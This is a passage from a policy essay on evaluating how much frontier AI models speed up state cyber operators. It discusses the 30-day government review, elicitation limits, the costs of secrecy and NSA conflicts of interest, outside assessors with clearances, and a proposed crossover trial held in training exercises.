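A government's own operators may also gain more or less than a rival's. An agent that gets into a network 60% of the time would add at least 30 percentage points for a rival team that gets in 30% of the time alone, but it sets no useful minimum on the gain for the earlier team with the private exploit. The rival may also have to use the model through stolen accounts with the safeguards on, while the government's operators have a copy with reduced safeguards.

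The agency could ask some of its operators to play the rival, using only the rival's known tools and methods. This seems worth doing, but the known methods come disproportionately from operations that defenders detected. Repeating the trial with an ally's operators would show whether the gain varies much between services, though allied services may work more like each other than like their adversaries.

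Another problem is that all of these operators may now use AI. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the NSA already had access to Mythos Preview in April. A control group without any model would show how operators worked last year, and a control group with an older model would measure only what the new one adds. A government could run both comparisons, but it would need more of its operators' time.

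### Thirty days with a model

Under Executive Order 14409, the government gets up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before its developer releases it to trusted partners. A model's results depend on the instructions testers write, the software they connect it to and how much text they let it process. Testers improve all of these by trial and error, a process evaluators call elicitation, so an early score can be much lower than what a team with more time would reach.

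A simple curve shows how much this could matter:

success measured on day t = success after long practice × (1 − e^(−t/T))

T is the number of days testers need to close about 63% of the gap between their first results and the best they could get. Suppose a model would succeed on 80% of attempts after long practice, and the threshold for concern is 50%.

| T | Success measured on day 30 | Result against a 50% threshold |
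|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 76% | Clearly above |
| 30 days | 51% | Barely above |
| 90 days | 23% | Well below |

The same model could test above or below the line, depending on how quickly the testers learned to use it. The figures are invented, and T for work at the elite level is not publicly known. But a foreign team that obtains the model can keep practising for as long as the model stays useful, so errors from a short review will mostly make the model look weaker than it is.

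Evaluators could reduce the problem by reusing software from earlier reviews and recording the score every week. A score that is still rising on day 30 is best reported as a minimum. They could also keep testing through ordinary access after the release and revise their findings, since the order does not prevent this.

The short window also makes it less likely that anyone will measure uplift. The order doesn't require it, so an agency will probably spend its 30 days on the required model assessment.

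### What secrecy costs

Several of the errors described earlier are known because researchers published enough detail to reveal them. UK AISI disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, Basque and colleagues' paper contains two different figures for the novices' rate without AI, and Hack The Box's two ratios turned out to come from two ways of averaging. A classified study could contain the same kinds of mistake, and only a few cleared colleagues would be able to notice them.

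Mingyan Liu's October memo on the order, written for the Federation of American Scientists, describes two mistakes that could follow. The NSA could designate a model that doesn't warrant it, which would delay the developer for no security benefit, or it could miss a dangerous one.

The Mythos exercise on classified systems shows another drawback of secrecy. The story still reached foreign governments, but the public doesn't have the details that would show whether Senator Warner or the official who spoke to the AP was right.

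A model's own developers may also not learn its classified test results if they lack security clearances, as Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Christopher Koopman, quoted by Breaking Defense, complained about a benchmark "you can't see or contest". This is a practical problem as well as a question of fairness, because a company that learns only that its model is covered can't tell whether the concern is the model's ability to find flaws or to avoid detection, so it doesn't know which safeguard to strengthen.

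Hickok adds that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators work from published criteria and outsiders can eventually review the records. The comparison is only partly fair, because publishing an exploit helps attackers, and publishing a crash test carries no similar risk. But it applies well to the number of people tested, the time they had and the tools given to the control group, because publishing these wouldn't help anyone break into a network.

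The NSA has a conflict of interest because it helps set the threshold, its director judges models against that threshold, and it has an offensive mission. In written answers to senators before he took office, Rudd (2026) promised a "strategic balance" between the roles he would hold. The NSA might designate a model too readily to get early access to it. It might also play down a finding of large uplift to keep using the model without drawing attention to it. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, but outsiders couldn't detect it if it had.

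The agency's supporters can reply that people who do this work are the best judges of it, and that the NSA would have trouble assessing the models without using them. The order also requires the director to consult several other officials and lets the voluntary framework attach use and nondisclosure conditions to the government's access. Barring testers from using a model in operations until the review ends would remove part of the incentive to designate it. It isn't known whether the unpublished framework contains such a condition.

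### Reasons for keeping the threshold secret

Hickok, though a critic, makes the good point that rivals could use an unclassified benchmark to work out which exploits the US government can and can't detect. A developer could also tune a model to score just below a published threshold, and published tasks would suffer the same contamination as public challenges.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the wider secrecy around the framework. It argues that the government has little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities. It compares the situation to early aviation, which took decades of regulation and research to become safe. The head start is a real benefit that a state would reasonably want to keep private.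 But if there is little to hide, publishing the framework would do little harm, and aviation became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, wrote to President Trump in September asking him to release the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They are among the strongest critics, but they accepted that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They also argued that sharing the framework with only the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

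There is a strong case for keeping the test tasks secret and a fair case for keeping the exact threshold secret. The case for keeping the method secret is weak, because readers need the method to judge a result and an attacker gains almost nothing from it.

### Outside assessors with clearances

In a memo for the Federation, Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) run the tests. These research organisations are usually managed by universities or non-profits and work mainly for one government sponsor. Liu names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four already do classified work and have secure facilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers couldn't become their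 funders.

The agencies named in the order would still write the benchmarks. A developer would volunteer a model, the Department of Defense would assign it to a centre, and the centre would test it on an isolated network and keep full logs. In a classified report, the centre would rate the model on each standard as exceeding the threshold, not exceeding it, or "undetermined". The NSA director would then decide. Adding "undetermined" is useful because a 30-day test will often be inconclusive, and a yes-or-no rating would hide that.

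The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which reprints the memo, gives rough costs of $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Even $20 million a year is twice CAISI's budget. Liu expects 20 to 30 staff-years of testing to cover 15 to 30 evaluations a year, or about one staff-year each. Fitting a staff-year into 30 days takes about 12 people working full time. The whole programme would need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress currently allows the department's centres.

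Liu bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal use. Independent assessors check each service against federal standards, and an agency official makes the final decision on risk. The FedRAMP standards are public, so anyone can see what an assessor was supposed to check, whereas in classified testing the standards, tests and reports would all be secret.

The centres would also be more independent of developers than of the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, funds them, and they must fully disclose their activities to their sponsor. The Government Accountability Office has raised concerns about weak oversight of such centres, contracts awarded without competition and missions that grow over time. Liu answers that these are problems of governance and cost, which don't much reduce the quality of the technical work. That is reasonable,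 but keeping the tester separate from the agency that wants the result depends on governance.

For measuring uplift, a larger weakness is that the centres would only check models against benchmarks. The memo doesn't propose comparing people with and without a model. Adding that comparison would take a manageable amount of staff time. The earlier example of 45 experts working for two days would add about 90 working days, or roughly 40% of a staff-year, to each evaluation.

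In a separate proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation also calls for a new centre of this kind at the Commerce Department. It would add staff and scale to what CAISI could do. Placing the assessor there would reduce the conflict of interest by putting it further from the NSA, but it would also be further from the operators and the secret tasks. Liu doubts that CAISI could do the job, because its budget is small and the order keeps authority with national security agencies.

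### Withheld data without classification

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme is an example of how to test AI models on data that is secret but not classified. Under its plan, dated 24 July (NIST, 2026), one group submits private datasets with a task attached and another group submits models. NIST runs the models on data that their developers never see, then publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. This prevents contamination, and nobody has to trust a developer's own test results.

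The programme has only just started, with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, its first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None involves cybersecurity. NIST hopes later to protect controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not officially secret. That might be enough for a realistic copy of a government network or for unpublished exercise records, but a working exploit for an unknown flaw would need stronger protection. The programme also tests models alone. Its most useful feature for cyber evaluators is that a neutral body holds the test and publishes scores in a fixed format.

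### Public summaries with secret annexes

An agency could also publish a short summary of each review and put the sensitive parts in a classified annex. Five senators asked for this format in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) about restrictions on AI models, requesting an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and what opportunity an affected company would have to submit technical evidence and appeal.

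Letting companies submit evidence could improve the tests as well as protect the companies. A developer that saw how its model got a score might spot a mistake in the setup, as with the router on Zero Energy, or show that the testers had configured the model badly. Its engineers would need clearances or a version of the results with the secrets removed.

The agency writes the summaries, so it could report the results that suit it and leave the rest in the annex. A list of items to report, fixed before anyone sees the results, would make this harder.

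### The nuclear precedent

In nuclear security, the US government has turned secret knowledge into something a company could use. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, began working with Anthropic to test whether the company's Claude models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. Government specialists could judge the answers against classified knowledge that Anthropic's staff didn't have.

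The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is becoming dangerous. The list was controlled but not classified, so engineers without security clearances could work with it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that separates harmless nuclear conversations from worrying ones. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

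A similar classifier would be harder to build for hacking. Few members of the public need detailed help with nuclear weapons, whereas defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. If 1 in 1,000 security conversations were harmful, a classifier that caught nearly all of those but wrongly flagged 4% of the others would raise about 40 false alarms for each real case. Hacking methods also change faster than nuclear physics, so the list would need constant revision.

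The NNSA and Anthropic built a filter, so their work doesn't show how to measure uplift, but the list suggests that a government can share the general features of a secret without revealing it. An agency could write an unclassified description of the work that slows its operators down, including the kind of task, how long it usually takes and what counts as good enough, without naming a target or a tool. Public evaluators could then build tasks to match that description and test them on penetration testers.

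### A trial in training exercises

Operators already spend time in exercises, so a trial inside one would take less time away from operations than a separate study. A large agency could realistically include sixteen operators. Each would do eight half-day tasks, four with the new model and four without it, in random order. They would use the model for some weeks beforehand, so that unfamiliarity didn't hide its value.

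Operators in the control condition would keep everything they have now, including older models. Each person would also do one task without any language models, to give a rough idea of their total effect.

With the variances assumed earlier for a crossover trial, this design would take 512 hours of operators' time and reliably detect speed-ups of about 1.4 times or more. If both variances were twice as large, the threshold would rise to about 1.7 times. The test could therefore still miss a modest gain. Pooling the results of two exercises would help, provided the model had not changed in between.

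Half the tasks could come from the agency's own work and the rest from an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order creates, in which the Treasury and other agencies validate software flaws and coordinate the patches. Some of those flaws will be confirmed but still unpublished. Evaluators could use them in an exercise and publish the tasks once vendors had fixed the flaws, so that outsiders could repeat that part of the trial. This would mean telling more people about unpatched flaws, so the evaluators should choose ones whose patch is nearly ready and never delay a patch to protect the test.

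The main outcome would be hours of expert work per task, counting unfinished tasks at the full time limit. Operators who weren't taking part would grade the work without knowing which tools produced it. The exercise's defending team, also unaware of who had the model, would record when it first noticed each intrusion.

Private penetration testers could also do the publishable tasks, which would show how well they stand in for state operators. Suppose the new model made the testers 1.6 times faster and the operators only 1.3 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, the operators' gain would be about 56% of the testers'. If a later model made the testers 2 times faster, researchers could roughly forecast a 1.5-times speedup for the operators without recruiting them again. A conversion based on one trial would be very uncertain, and the ratio could change as models improve.

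| | Public summary | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Number, range of experience, how many dropped out | Names, units and specialisms |
| Tasks | Type, time limit, and full text once the flaws are patched | Tasks based on the agency's own tools |
| Tools | The models in each condition and the weeks of practice | The private software |
| Speed | The overall ratio, with its confidence interval | Hours for each task |
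| Detection | Whether the model changed how soon defenders noticed | The methods that worked |

A speed ratio reveals less than a success rate. If an agency reported that its operators worked 1.6 times faster with a model, a rival would learn that the model was useful, which the developer's own benchmarks probably suggest already. The rival wouldn't learn how often those operators fail or what they find difficult.

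It would be easier to start testing with defensive staff, whose results are less sensitive than those of attackers. The UK government's openly published *When AI leaves the lab* describes the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's work applying frontier models to real government cyber defence. A trial with defenders would also test the random assignment, time records and grading before an offensive unit had to give up any time.

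The agency should commit to publishing the summary before the exercise begins. Otherwise it might release small gains and classify large ones, and the public record would understate the gains. The agency could keep the analysis plan secret and still publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string computed from the document that would change if anyone altered the text. Cleared auditors could later recompute the hash and check that the agency had followed its original plan.
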